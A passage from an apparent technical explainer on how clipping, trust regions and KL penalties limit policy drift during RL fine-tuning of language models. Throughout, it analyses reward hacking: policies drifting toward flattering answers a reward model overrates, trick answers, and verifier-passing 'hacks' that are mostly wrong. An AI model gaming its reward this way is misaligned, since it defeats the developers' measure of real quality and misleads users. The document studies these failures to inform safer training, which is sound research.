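An answer that starts with a probability of one in a thousand passes 90% after 42 updates, even though every update stays within its limit. The probability grows exponentially while it is small, so an answer that starts at one in a million, rare enough for a check of the starting policy to miss, takes only 80 updates.

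Language-model recipes often clip the probability ratio of each token instead of the whole answer, which lets the answer's probability grow faster. A ten-token phrase whose tokens each have probability 0.5 starts with a probability of about 0.001. If every token's probability moves as far as the limits allow, the phrase's probability passes 0.9 after 18 updates.

The example shows what the limit permits. A real run would drift that far only if nearly every update pushed in this direction, and an answer this rare would seldom appear in a batch unless the batches were large. But real clipping is looser than the example assumes, because ratios can move outside the clipping range.

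Many implementations also use *early stopping*, which stops training on a batch once the measured KL from the rollout policy passes a threshold. According to *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026), this bounds the drift from reusing a batch several times. Like clipping, it resets with each new batch.

### Reward errors and sampling noise

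Updates push the policy in the same direction when they share a cause that persists across batches. If a reward model overrates flattering answers whatever the prompt, those answers keep getting above-average scores, and each gradient contains a push toward flattery. The effects of sampling noise tend to cancel because each batch draws new samples, which makes the noise largely independent between batches. For example, a mediocre answer may get a high advantage in one batch because the other answers to its prompt were worse, while a similar answer gets a low advantage in the next batch because the others were better.

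The consistent part of each update can be much smaller than the noise and still account for most of the drift in the end. Suppose each update moves the policy one unit in the direction of the reward error and ten units in a random direction. After 100 updates, the consistent part has covered 100 units and the noise typically about 10 × √100 = 100. After 1,000 updates, the distances are 1,000 and about 316. KL grows roughly with the square of distance, so the reward error then accounts for about ten times as much KL as the noise.

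Larger batches reduce only the noise in the gradient. Some algorithms scale every update to the same KL, as *CriticHack* did by adjusting the learning rate. With these algorithms, less noise makes successive updates point in more similar directions, so the policy can end up farther from its start under the same per-update target.

An accurate reward also produces steps that point in the same direction, for the same reason. Fast growth in the distance from the starting policy therefore shows that training has a consistent direction, which may be good or bad.

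Rad and colleagues also separate a random part from a consistent part in their analysis of noisy checkers. The random part, which they compare to genetic drift in a small population, shrinks with the square root of the number of answers sampled per prompt. The consistent part depends on J, their measure of how well the checker distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. In their calculation, clipping leaves the consistent part unchanged to first order when the learning rate is small compared with the clipping range.

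Two of Rad and colleagues' experiments on programming tasks used clipping, no KL penalty and 1,410 gradient steps, but differed in how the checker made mistakes. In the first, it accepted half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so the reward was random. Validation accuracy finished at 13.4%, against about 12.8% before training. In the second, the checker accepted half of the correct answers but 60% of the wrong ones, and with this consistent bias toward wrong answers, accuracy fell to 0.16%. These results measure accuracy, not KL, so the policy may have drifted under the random reward in ways that didn't affect accuracy. Rad and colleagues also note that overlong answers automatically got no reward, which may have made the second checker worse than its nominal error rates.

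*Simple Flow Gradient* (2026) moved the weights of pretrained robot policies either at random or along the gradient of a learned critic, a network that predicts future reward. Random weight changes had to be about a hundred times as large as those along the gradient to alter the robot's actions by the same amount. Even when both kinds of change altered the actions equally, the random ones reduced the success rate less.

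### Straight-line drift in language models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, tested whether noisy updates add up to steady movement. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an automatic checker determines the reward. The researchers fitted a straight line to the path of each weight over training, and to the log-probability of each token in a fixed set of texts from the base model. Across 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three training algorithms, the typical fit had an R² above 0.7 (1 would be a perfect line). The pattern remained when they replaced the optimizer with plain gradient descent or raised the learning rate tenfold.

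R² somewhat overstates how straight the path is, since a straight line fitted to a pure random walk over time has an average R² of about 0.44. The extrapolation experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues are stronger evidence, because the direction of a random walk's next step can't be predicted. They took the difference between two saved versions of a model and kept adding it to the weights without further training. By alternating 20 ordinary training steps with 100 extrapolated ones, they reached an accuracy of over 38% on a set of competition maths problems after 180 training steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training alone. For this to work, later updates must largely have repeated the direction of earlier ones.

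Their explanation is that the quirks of individual answers cancel out, leaving what successful answers have in common. Assuming the model changes little, they prove that the gradient stays close to a fixed direction, the average gradient of successful answers at the start of training. Successful answers are those the checker accepted, so if it wrongly accepts one kind of answer often enough, that kind contributes to the fixed direction. KL from the starting policy also grew roughly quadratically in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs.

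A reward error may not matter until the policy discovers it, and the direction of training can then change. In a study they describe as preliminary, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems that contained a loophole. The proxy reward rose to about 0.9 within about 50 steps, while the true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data. They compared the main direction of the accumulated weight change at step 20 with that at step 80. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in the run that exploited the loophole.

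Such a turn does little to slow the growth in distance. If the Gaussian policy takes 50 steps in one direction and 50 at right angles to it (which requires at least two output dimensions), it ends 50 nats from its start instead of 100. The total still grows with the square of the number of steps.

Deng and colleagues also tried restricting the direction of updates instead of their size. They took a few supervised training steps on clean data, found the main directions of the resulting weight change, and projected every later gradient onto them. The true reward was still 0.51 to 0.53 after two passes through the data. Projection discards part of each gradient, so slower movement may explain some of the benefit. However, the peak true reward was also slightly higher than in ordinary training.

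### A lower bound on the sum of step KLs

Kim, Lan and Montreuil (2026), in *Coupling-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Graph Games*, proved a result about drift under clipping, specifically about the sum of the KL divergences between successive policies on iterations where no sample reaches the clipping limit. Their application is planning pairs of networks, such as hydrogen stations and the plants that supply them, but the mathematics is general.

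An update of that kind is an ordinary gradient step. If the advantage estimates contain noise with a variance of at least σ², its expected KL divergence is at least about

½ · α² · σ² · λ_min(F)

Here α is the learning rate, and λ_min(F), the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, measures how much the policy responds to the weight change that affects it least. Each such iteration adds at least this much, so the sum over K iterations grows at least in proportion to K and eventually exceeds any fixed bound.

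Kim and colleagues limit their claim to iterations on which the clip is inactive, and they do not assert that PPO's drift diverges in practice. The claim is also not an impossibility result for PPO in general, since the clipping range, learning rate and number of passes all affect when the clip is inactive.

The argument also needs α and λ_min(F) to stay above some minimum. A neural network's weights can usually be changed in some ways that leave the policy exactly or almost exactly as it was, so λ_min(F) is zero or close to it, and the formula guarantees hardly any drift. When the clip is inactive, the learning rate limits how far each update moves the policy. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) found that PPO without clipping still kept successive policies close on eight simulated robot tasks, because the learning rate was small.

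A growing sum of step KLs doesn't imply a growing distance from the starting policy. A policy that moves back and forth between two points keeps adding to the sum without drifting farther away. The sum can also greatly understate the drift. In the clipping example, the 42 step KLs, each computed with the newer policy as the first argument, add up to 0.13 nats, while the KL from the final policy to the starting policy is 6.0 nats.

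Experiments by Kim and colleagues show that the sum of per-update divergences is a poor measure of total drift. In their ten PPO runs, the sum after 1,000 iterations ranged from 0.003 to 2.21 nats, with a mean of 0.49. A policy that reached this mean in 1,000 equal steps would be about 0.49 nats from its start if the steps went in random directions, but about 490 nats away if they all went in the same direction.

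### Steps that shrink

One way to keep the total finite is to make each update smaller than the last. Kim and colleagues prove such a result for an idealized update that multiplies each action's probability by exp(advantage/λ_k) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger λ_k means a smaller step. They let λ_k grow as λ(k+1)^(3/2), where k counts updates from zero. If no advantage estimate exceeds B in size, the KL of each step is at most about

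B² / ( 2λ²(k+1)³ )

The series 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … converges to about 1.202, so with B = λ = 1 the step KLs add up to at most about 0.60 nats, however long training continues. The total variation distances between successive policies also have a finite sum, so the policy converges. With the same constants, the distance to the starting policy is at most about 3.4 nats, because the changes in log-probability add up in this kind of update. The theorem does not cover the algorithm used in the experiments, which approximates the idealized update and has no explicit KL term.

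To guarantee that total drift stays bounded, the sum of the step lengths, which are proportional to the square roots of the step KLs, must be finite. A finite sum of the KLs themselves is not enough in general. For example, if the Gaussian policy's first step is 0.01 nats and all its steps point the same way, the policy can drift without limit even though its step KLs have a finite sum.

| KL of step k (nats) | Sum of step KLs, without end | KL from start after 100 steps | KL from start after 10,000 steps |
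|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Infinite | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01/k | Infinite | 3.5 | 394 |
| 0.01/k² | 0.016 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 0.01/k³ | 0.012 | 0.058 | 0.067 |

With steps of 0.01/k², the step KLs never add up to more than about 0.016 nats. But the lengths follow the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit, so the policy keeps moving away from its start, though very slowly. With steps of 0.01/k³, the rate in the theorem, the policy never gets more than about 0.068 nats from its start.

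Ordinary learning-rate schedules limit drift less strictly. Many runs reduce the learning rate linearly to zero over a planned number of updates. This halves the average step length, which cuts the total drift for aligned updates to about a quarter, from 100 nats to 25 in the Gaussian example. Planning twice as many updates brings the total back to 100.

Making every step smaller by the same factor only delays drift from the starting policy. If the learning rate is 150 times lower, steps in the same direction take 150 times as many updates to cover the same distance. *Simple Flow Gradient* tested this reduction on its robot policies. The success rate still collapsed early in training, but it later recovered to 85%, compared with 60% for the best run with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy.

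A schedule that shrinks the per-update limit fast enough to keep total drift finite restricts useful learning as much as harmful drift. Developers also have to choose its constants before training, when they don't yet know how far the policy can move before the proxy reward stops tracking the true one.

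## What a penalty on total distance does

A total-distance penalty makes distance from the starting policy part of the objective. Instead of the average proxy reward alone, the optimizer maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_0)

Here E_π[r] is the average proxy reward of answers drawn from π, and β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of distance from the starting policy. With β = 0.05, a policy 8 nats from its start has a penalty of 0.4, whether it got there in 10 updates or 10,000.

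### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, the best trade between reward and distance has a simple formula. Define

π*(y) = π_0(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers y, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln( π*(y)/π_0(y) ) + β ln Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

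The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference" because it is the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. If one answer scores 0.2 more than another, its probability relative to the other rises about 7-fold when β = 0.1 and about 22,000-fold when β = 0.02. An answer that the starting policy can't produce stays impossible, whatever its score.

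The chatbot from the earlier example, which starts with 10% flattering answers, has these optima:

| β | Flattering answers | KL from start (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0 | 0.720 | 0.680 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.002 | 0.724 | 0.676 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.790 | 0.610 |
| 0.02 | 99.96% | 2.3 | 0.900 | 0.500 |

The optimum depends on the reward, β and the starting policy, but not on the number of updates. With β = 0.1, once the share of flattering answers reaches 45%, raising it further doesn't improve the objective, and the penalty pulls it back if it overshoots. With clipping alone, the share would keep rising toward 100%, and ε would affect only how fast.

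The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward changes the optimum in the same way as halving β. In practice the useful values are small. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that human ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. Values this small still allow the policy to move far from its starting point. If β is 0.02 and all other answers score the same, an answer with a starting probability of one in a million needs a reward only 0.28 higher than the rest to make up half of the optimal policy's output.

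### Origins in KL control

The penalty comes from *KL control*, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes a task reward while staying close to a "prior" policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied it to neural networks that write melodies and design molecules in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). They trained a network on existing melodies, froze a copy as the prior, and then used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with rules of music theory. Their objective was the average reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the frozen copy, so c played the role of β. They used the penalty partly because hand-written rewards often can't be fully trusted. Rules of harmony capture only part of what makes a melody pleasant, and the rest had to come from what the network had learned from real melodies.

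Jaques and colleagues also mention Ψ-learning, an older KL-control method whose original version used the policy from the previous iteration as its prior. That prior limits how far each update moves the policy, whereas the same formula with a frozen prior penalizes total distance from the starting policy.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to large language models with a learned reward. They trained GPT-2 with PPO to continue stories in a given style and to summarize texts, and replaced the reward r of each answer with

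r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π_0(y|x) )

where x is the prompt. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the second term is β times the KL divergence. They gave three purposes for it: to keep the outputs varied, to hold the policy near the kinds of text on which the reward model could be trusted, and, in the style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic. Their labelers judged only style, so nothing else in the objective rewarded sense. When they left the penalty out but still used PPO, the model produced strings of disconnected words.

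On one task with a known reward, they also compared their trained policies with the theoretical optimum, which they estimated by sampling from the starting policy and reweighting the samples by exp(r/β). After 2 million training samples, the policies earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL, but longer training closed most of the gap. A training run can therefore end before reaching π*, and its final KL depends on more than β.

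### Adjusting β to reach a target

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the start, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β:

e = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

With a target of 10 nats and a measured KL of 11, the relative error e is 0.1 and the penalty coefficient β rises by 1%. At 20 nats, e is capped at 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that rate, doubling β takes about 35 adjustments. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, measured over whole continuations of 24 tokens.

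When the penalty is on total distance from the starting policy, an overshoot stays in the measured KL, and β keeps rising until the policy is back within the target. PPO's adaptive penalty measures KL from the policy before the current update, so the next batch's measurement no longer includes the overshoot.

The controller can work badly when the policy moves faster than β can respond. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the policy moved so far from its start that the penalty dominated the objective, and the reward began to fall midway through the run. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) also used adaptive control, but discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20 because such runs tended to exploit the reward with repetitive text. According to Lambert, developers have since gone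 back to a small fixed β, or dropped the penalty in many recipes for reasoning models.

### How much reward error a KL budget allows

At the optimum, the penalty can't exceed the gain in proxy reward, because otherwise the starting policy would score better. The KL is therefore at most the gain divided by β. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a similar ceiling holds throughout training when a checker gives every answer a reward of 0 or 1, the starting policy is the reference, and training follows the exact gradient. If the checker accepts 40% of answers at first and β is 0.05, the reward can rise by at most 0.6, so the KL can't exceed 0.6/0.05 = 12 nats. Real training takes finite steps along noisy gradients, so it can overshoot this ceiling.

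How much such a ceiling helps depends on how large the average error can become at a given KL, where the error is again the proxy reward minus the true reward.

*Pinsker's inequality* gives the simplest bound. The total variation distance between two policies, which is the most by which the probability of any kind of output can differ between them, is at most √(KL/2). Moya and colleagues apply this to the probability that an answer passes the checker but is wrong. That probability can rise by at most 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats and at most 50 at 0.5 nats. The bound reaches 100 points at 2 nats, so it is uninformative from there upward, including at the targets of 6 to 10 nats above.

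A cap of a few nats on the KL divergence from the starting policy keeps the frequency of a rare behavior below 100%, but can still let it become common. Suppose the starting policy behaves in a certain way once in a million answers. If training changes only how often the policy does this, the frequency can reach about 18% with a KL of 2 nats and 63% with 8 nats.

The size of the errors matters as well as their frequency, and the derivation of π* already contains a bound on it. KL(π‖π*) can't be negative for any reward function, including one made of the error alone. Putting the error in place of r, and λ in place of 1/β, gives

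E_π[error] ≤ ( KL(π‖π_0) + ln E_π0[ exp(λ · error) ] ) / λ for every λ > 0

This is the *Donsker–Varadhan inequality*. The left side is the average error under the trained policy, and the right side depends only on the KL divergence and the distribution of the error under the starting policy. Developers can study that distribution before training, when they can't yet check the trained policy's error. The exponential weights large errors heavily, so the second term measures how often the reward model badly overrates the starting policy's answers.

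If the errors under the starting policy follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the logarithm equals λ²σ²/2. The best choice of λ is then √(2·KL)/σ, and the bound becomes

E_π[error] ≤ σ · √(2·KL)

At 2 nats the average error is at most 2σ, and at 8 nats at most 4σ. About one in 32,000 of the starting policy's answers has an error of 4σ or more, so a policy at 8 nats could write answers that are, on average, as overrated as those. But unlike Pinsker's inequality, this bound is still informative at 8 nats, and it grows only with the square root of the KL.

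A policy reaches the bound only if it selects answers purely for their error, but training selects for the sum of true reward and error. If the two are independent and normally distributed with the same σ, the optimal policy at 8 nats gains about 5.7σ in proxy reward, and half of that gain is real. The true reward keeps rising with KL, but more slowly than the proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) states more generally that loosening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error is independent of the true reward, neither has extreme outliers, and the true reward has no upper limit.

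Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors are not independent of quality. They give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality but are large for middling answers and absent for the best and worst. No matter how high the score threshold is, the answers that reach it are mostly middling ones whose errors happened to be large and positive. The inequality above doesn't require independence, so it still caps the error in this case, but that doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

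### When errors have heavy tails

The bound is useless if ln E_π0[exp(λ · error)] is infinite. This happens when the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, but a normal distribution is not.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL as close to zero as one likes. Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the share of answers scoring above it to c/t, for some constant c. Those answers alone contribute at least c to the average. If the starting policy exceeded t with probability q, the cost is roughly

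(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / q )

With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t rises. Suppose an answer's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (for t ≥ 1), and the aim is an average error of at least 10:

| Threshold t | Starting share above t | New share | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
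| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

With normally distributed errors and σ = 1, the same average error would cost at least 50 nats.

In the last row, 99.999% of the answers are unchanged, so the true reward has hardly changed while the proxy reward has increased enormously. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. No value of β prevents it, because the proxy reward can grow without limit while the distance penalty stays close to zero. In the formula for π*, Z is infinite, so no optimal policy exists.

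They expect a hard cap on KL to do little better. They argue informally that a policy that has reached the cap can still raise its score by making rare overrated answers more extreme, and can stay within the cap by letting the quality of its other answers slip. Bounding the reward does rule out the catastrophe. Rewards from a checker that gives only 0 or 1 can't be heavy-tailed, but they have a different problem, discussed below.

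It is unclear how often the condition holds for learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On ordinary chat outputs, the larger model's scores were approximately normal. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked light-tailed, while the larger model's were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scores extremely highly. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests that these models had no extreme scores that a policy could exploit at low KL divergence, although a search can cover only a tiny part of all possible texts. The theorem also guarantees only that such low-KL policies exist, and training may well find a different policy with a high reward.

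### The same bound under a per-update limit

A per-update limit implies a bound on the error only through the total distance it allows. With a limit of δ nats, N updates in the same direction can move the policy roughly N²δ nats from its start, as in the Gaussian example of the last section. Inserting this into the bound for normally distributed errors gives

σ · √(2N²δ) = N · σ · √(2δ)

If the updates all point in the same direction and δ = 0.01, each one adds 0.14σ to the average error that the limit permits. If their directions are random, the total distance after N updates is about Nδ, and the permitted error grows with the square root of N.

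| Updates | Bound on average error, same direction | Bound, random directions | Bound, total KL held at 8 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 4.0σ | 0.7σ | 4σ |
| 100 | 14σ | 1.4σ | 4σ |
| 1,000 | 141σ | 4.5σ | 4σ |

The first column applies to a consistent reward error, which pushes every update the same way. After 28 aligned updates, the per-update limit protects no better than a cap of 8 nats, and it protects less with each further update. The figure of 141σ means that the limit no longer excludes anything by then, since errors that large probably don't exist for any text.

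The table assumes that δ applies to whole answers. If it applies to each token, the policy can move 5 nats on a 500-token answer in a single update, which allows an average error of 3.2σ. Two such updates in the same direction allow 6.3σ.

One could instead apply the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to each update separately, with the rollout policy in place of π_0. The bound on that update would be tight, but it would depend on how the reward model's errors are distributed over the rollout policy's answers, which nobody has checked after the first few rounds. When distance is measured from π_0, σ refers to a fixed policy, so developers can estimate it once from a labeled sample. With heavy-tailed errors, neither a per-update limit nor a limit on total distance helps. The change in the last row of the previous table is only 0.0003 nats, well within a single update of 0.01.

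### Amount without direction

All these bounds concern how far the policy moves, and a policy can satisfy them whether it gets better or worse. In the chatbot example, the true reward at the optimum was below its starting value for every β, and a stricter penalty only made the drop smaller.

Moya and colleagues turn this into an impossibility result for checkers that accept every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Imagine two worlds with the same checker, where the accepted answers that are correct in one world are hacks in the other, and vice versa. The prompts, answers and rewards are the same in both worlds, so training makes the same updates. An update that makes hacks rarer in one world therefore makes correct answers rarer in the other. So no method that relies only on the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. A KL penalty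 adds no information about correctness, because it depends only on the current policy and the reference policy.

The result rules out a guarantee that covers every possible pattern of errors. A penalty can still help on a particular task, and the formula for π* shows one way it might. With rewards of 0 and 1, π* multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a prompt by the same factor, which preserves the starting policy's ratio of hacks to correct answers. Hacks that were rare among accepted answers at the start therefore remain rare at the optimum. Without the penalty, a policy that produces only hacks earns the same reward as one that produces only correct answers. Actual training may not preserve the ratio. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B on a digit-replacement task with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. The starting model had learned from equal numbers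 of correct answers and hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, and 2.2% were correct.

A coding mistake showed Ziegler and colleagues that a policy can stay close to its start and still go wrong. A change to their code reversed the sign of the reward, but the model was still pulled toward natural language. They describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, in fluent prose, even when the story opened innocently.

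The penalty also pulls the policy back from good changes. If training has made the policy more accurate than the starting policy, the penalty pulls it toward its old mistakes as strongly as it would toward good behavior. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) make this objection to distance limits in general in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that such limits restrict how hard training optimizes the proxy without correcting it, and can suppress valuable improvements. They propose changing the reward signal instead.

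The penalty also averages over prompts. The average can be 0.1 nats when the policy is unchanged on 99% of prompts and has moved 10 nats on the other 1%. If that 1% consists of medical questions, the bound for those answers is 4.5σ, even though the logged average looks negligible. Moya and colleagues similarly point out that the average number of hacks can fall while hacks become more common on some prompts.

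Finally, the size of a change in nats has little to do with its importance. Raising a one-in-a-million behavior to one answer in a hundred moves the policy about 0.08 nats, as an earlier example showed, but it is a serious failure if the behavior is giving dangerous instructions. Beginning every answer with a stock phrase that the starting policy used once in 3,000 answers moves the policy 8 nats, a hundred times as far, and may be harmless. A limit on total distance loose enough to allow the stock phrase would easily allow the dangerous instructions too.

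### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Everything so far assumes that the software really penalizes KL(π_θ‖π_0). Often it doesn't quite. The exact divergence is a sum over all possible answers, so implementations estimate it from the sampled tokens. Let ℓ be the logarithm of a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference. Two common estimates are

k1 = ℓ and k3 = exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

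Both estimates are correct on average, but the optimizer uses the gradient of the penalty, and a correct estimate can have the wrong gradient. The outcome depends on whether the code subtracts the estimate from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, or adds it to the loss and differentiates it.

Subtracting k1 from the reward gives the right gradient, but adding it to the loss gives no gradient on average. The reference policy drops out of the derivative, and the remaining term averages to zero because probabilities always add up to 1. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show that a penalty can be in the code and be logged accurately without restraining the policy. It also proves that adding ℓ²/2 to the loss is a correct alternative to subtracting k1 from the reward when the samples come from the current policy.

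GRPO adds the k3 estimate of KL divergence to the loss. The pull back toward the reference on a sampled token should be proportional to ℓ, the log of the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. With k3, it is proportional to 1 − exp(−ℓ) instead. The two nearly agree when ℓ is small. For a token that has become 100 times as likely as under the reference, the correct value is 4.6 and the k3 value is 0.99. At 10,000 times, they are 9.2 and 1.0. The k3 pull therefore barely increases as the policy moves further toward outputs that the starting policy rarely produced.

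For a single choice, k3 in the loss penalizes, on average, the divergence in the other order, KL(π_0‖π_θ). If an output's probability rises from one in a million to one in two, KL(π_θ‖π_0) is 6.2 nats, but KL(π_0‖π_θ) is only 0.69. The bounds on reward error all use KL(π_θ‖π_0), so a small value of KL(π_0‖π_θ) offers much less protection.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four combinations by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on maths problems. Subtracting k1 from the reward was stable and gave better results than the versions with incorrect gradients, both on maths and on science questions outside the training task. Adding k1 to the loss made training unstable at several values of β, and subtracting k3 from the reward made training collapse. GRPO's version was stable despite its incorrect gradient.

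When a batch is reused for several updates, its samples come from the rollout policy rather than the current one, so a penalty in the loss needs the same probability-ratio correction as the advantages. Liu and colleagues found that implementations commonly omit this correction. For all these reasons, two runs with the same β can be restrained by quite different amounts, and the KL measured from the policy's own samples is a better guide than β to which of the bounds above apply.

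## Repeated small steps and references that move

Under idealized conditions, limiting the size of each update leads to the same policies as penalizing total distance from the starting policy. A run that penalizes only the distance from the previous policy then passes through the policies that would be optimal under weaker and weaker penalties on distance from the start.

### The β/K identity

Take the penalized objective from the last section and put the policy from the previous round, π_prev, in place of the starting policy. Each round then maximizes

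E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_prev)

The formula for the optimal policy holds for any reference, so the solution is

π_new(y) = π_prev(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Every round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If the reward stays the same, two rounds multiply it by exp(2r/β), and after K rounds

π_K(y) = π_0(y) · exp( K·r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is again whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by β and multiplying by K is the same as dividing by β/K, so π_K is also the policy that maximizes

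E_π[r] − (β/K) · KL(π‖π_0)

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem and calls β/K the effective temperature. The same accumulation occurs outside language models. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) points out that a training method for diffusion models has an optimum of this form relative to its old policy, so repeatedly updating the reference can strengthen the tilt toward high rewards.

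### Three answers over fifty rounds

Suppose a model can give three kinds of answer to a prompt. Ordinary answers have a reward of 0.5 and careful ones 0.7, and the reward model scores both correctly. Trick answers are worthless, but the reward model gives them 0.9. The starting policy produces them once in a thousand samples. With β = 1 in every round, the exact solutions are:

| Rounds K | Equivalent penalty β/K | Ordinary | Careful | Trick | KL from start (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
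|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 69.9% | 30.0% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| 1 | 1 | 65.5% | 34.3% | 0.14% | 0.004 | 0.569 | 0.568 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 45.9% | 53.6% | 0.5% | 0.13 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| 13 | 0.077 | 14.2% | 82.1% | 3.7% | 0.73 | 0.679 | 0.646 |
| 50 | 0.02 | <0.001% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 6.8 | 0.897 | 0.009 |

Each round moves the policy at most about 0.005 nats from the previous round's policy, half of TRPO's usual limit. The true reward rises for the first 13 rounds because careful answers gain more than trick answers. By round 22 it is below its starting value, and by round 50 it is nearly zero.

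So with exact steps, the number of rounds limits the total distance. Stopping after 5 rounds gives the same policy as training to convergence with a total-distance penalty of 0.2, and stopping after 50 matches a penalty of 0.02. A tighter per-round limit doesn't change the path the policy takes. With β = 10, each round moves the policy about a hundredth as far in nats, but training still reaches the policy in the last row of the table, in round 500.

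Shu and colleagues also show that as K/β grows, the average proxy reward rises at a rate equal to its variance under the current policy, which is never negative. By the same calculation, the true reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy, so it rises as long as the two are positively correlated among the policy's current answers. In the example, trick answers become common enough to turn the correlation negative at about round 13. The correlation was positive at the start, so checking the reward model on the starting policy's answers would have been misleading about round 50.

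If β varies between rounds, its reciprocals add up. A round with β = 1 and a round with β = 0.5 give 1 + 2 = 3, the same as a single round with β = 1/3. Kim and colleagues shrink their steps with the schedule λ(k+1)^(3/2), whose reciprocals add up to about 2.6/λ. For a single choice with a fixed reward, the equivalent total-distance penalty therefore never falls below about 0.38λ. In ordinary training, the equivalent penalty goes to zero as the rounds continue.

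A hard cap on KL(π‖π_prev) also gives an exponential tilt, with a β that varies by round. TRPO and PPO's adaptive penalty use KL(π_prev‖π) instead, which makes little difference when steps are small. The identity describes clipping only loosely, because clipping stops an answer at a fixed probability ratio however large its reward is.

One strong tilt and many weak ones lead to the same policy, but the weak ones can make better use of samples. Suppose the starting policy passes a checker 1% of the time and the target policy should pass at least 90% of the time. Shu and colleagues prove a bound that implies 1,000 reweighted answers from the starting policy are then worth at most about 12 answers from the target. Moving in stages and drawing fresh samples at each stage avoids this loss.

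### What the identity assumes

The derivation assumes exact steps, a fixed reward, and a policy that can change the probability of each answer independently, and real training has none of these.

An ordinary gradient step covers only a fraction of an exact round, and the size of that fraction depends on the learning rate. The number of updates in a training log therefore does not equal K, though more updates generally mean a larger K.

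Steps can be wrong as well as incomplete. If a round leaves an error in the log-probability of some answer, the next round starts from it, so errors accumulate alongside the reward. If the errors are independent, their sum grows with √K, and the reward term, which grows with K, eventually dominates it. But a network may make the same error every time. For instance, whenever training makes detailed answers more likely, shared weights might also make long, empty ones more likely. Such an error grows in proportion to K, as if it were part of the reward.

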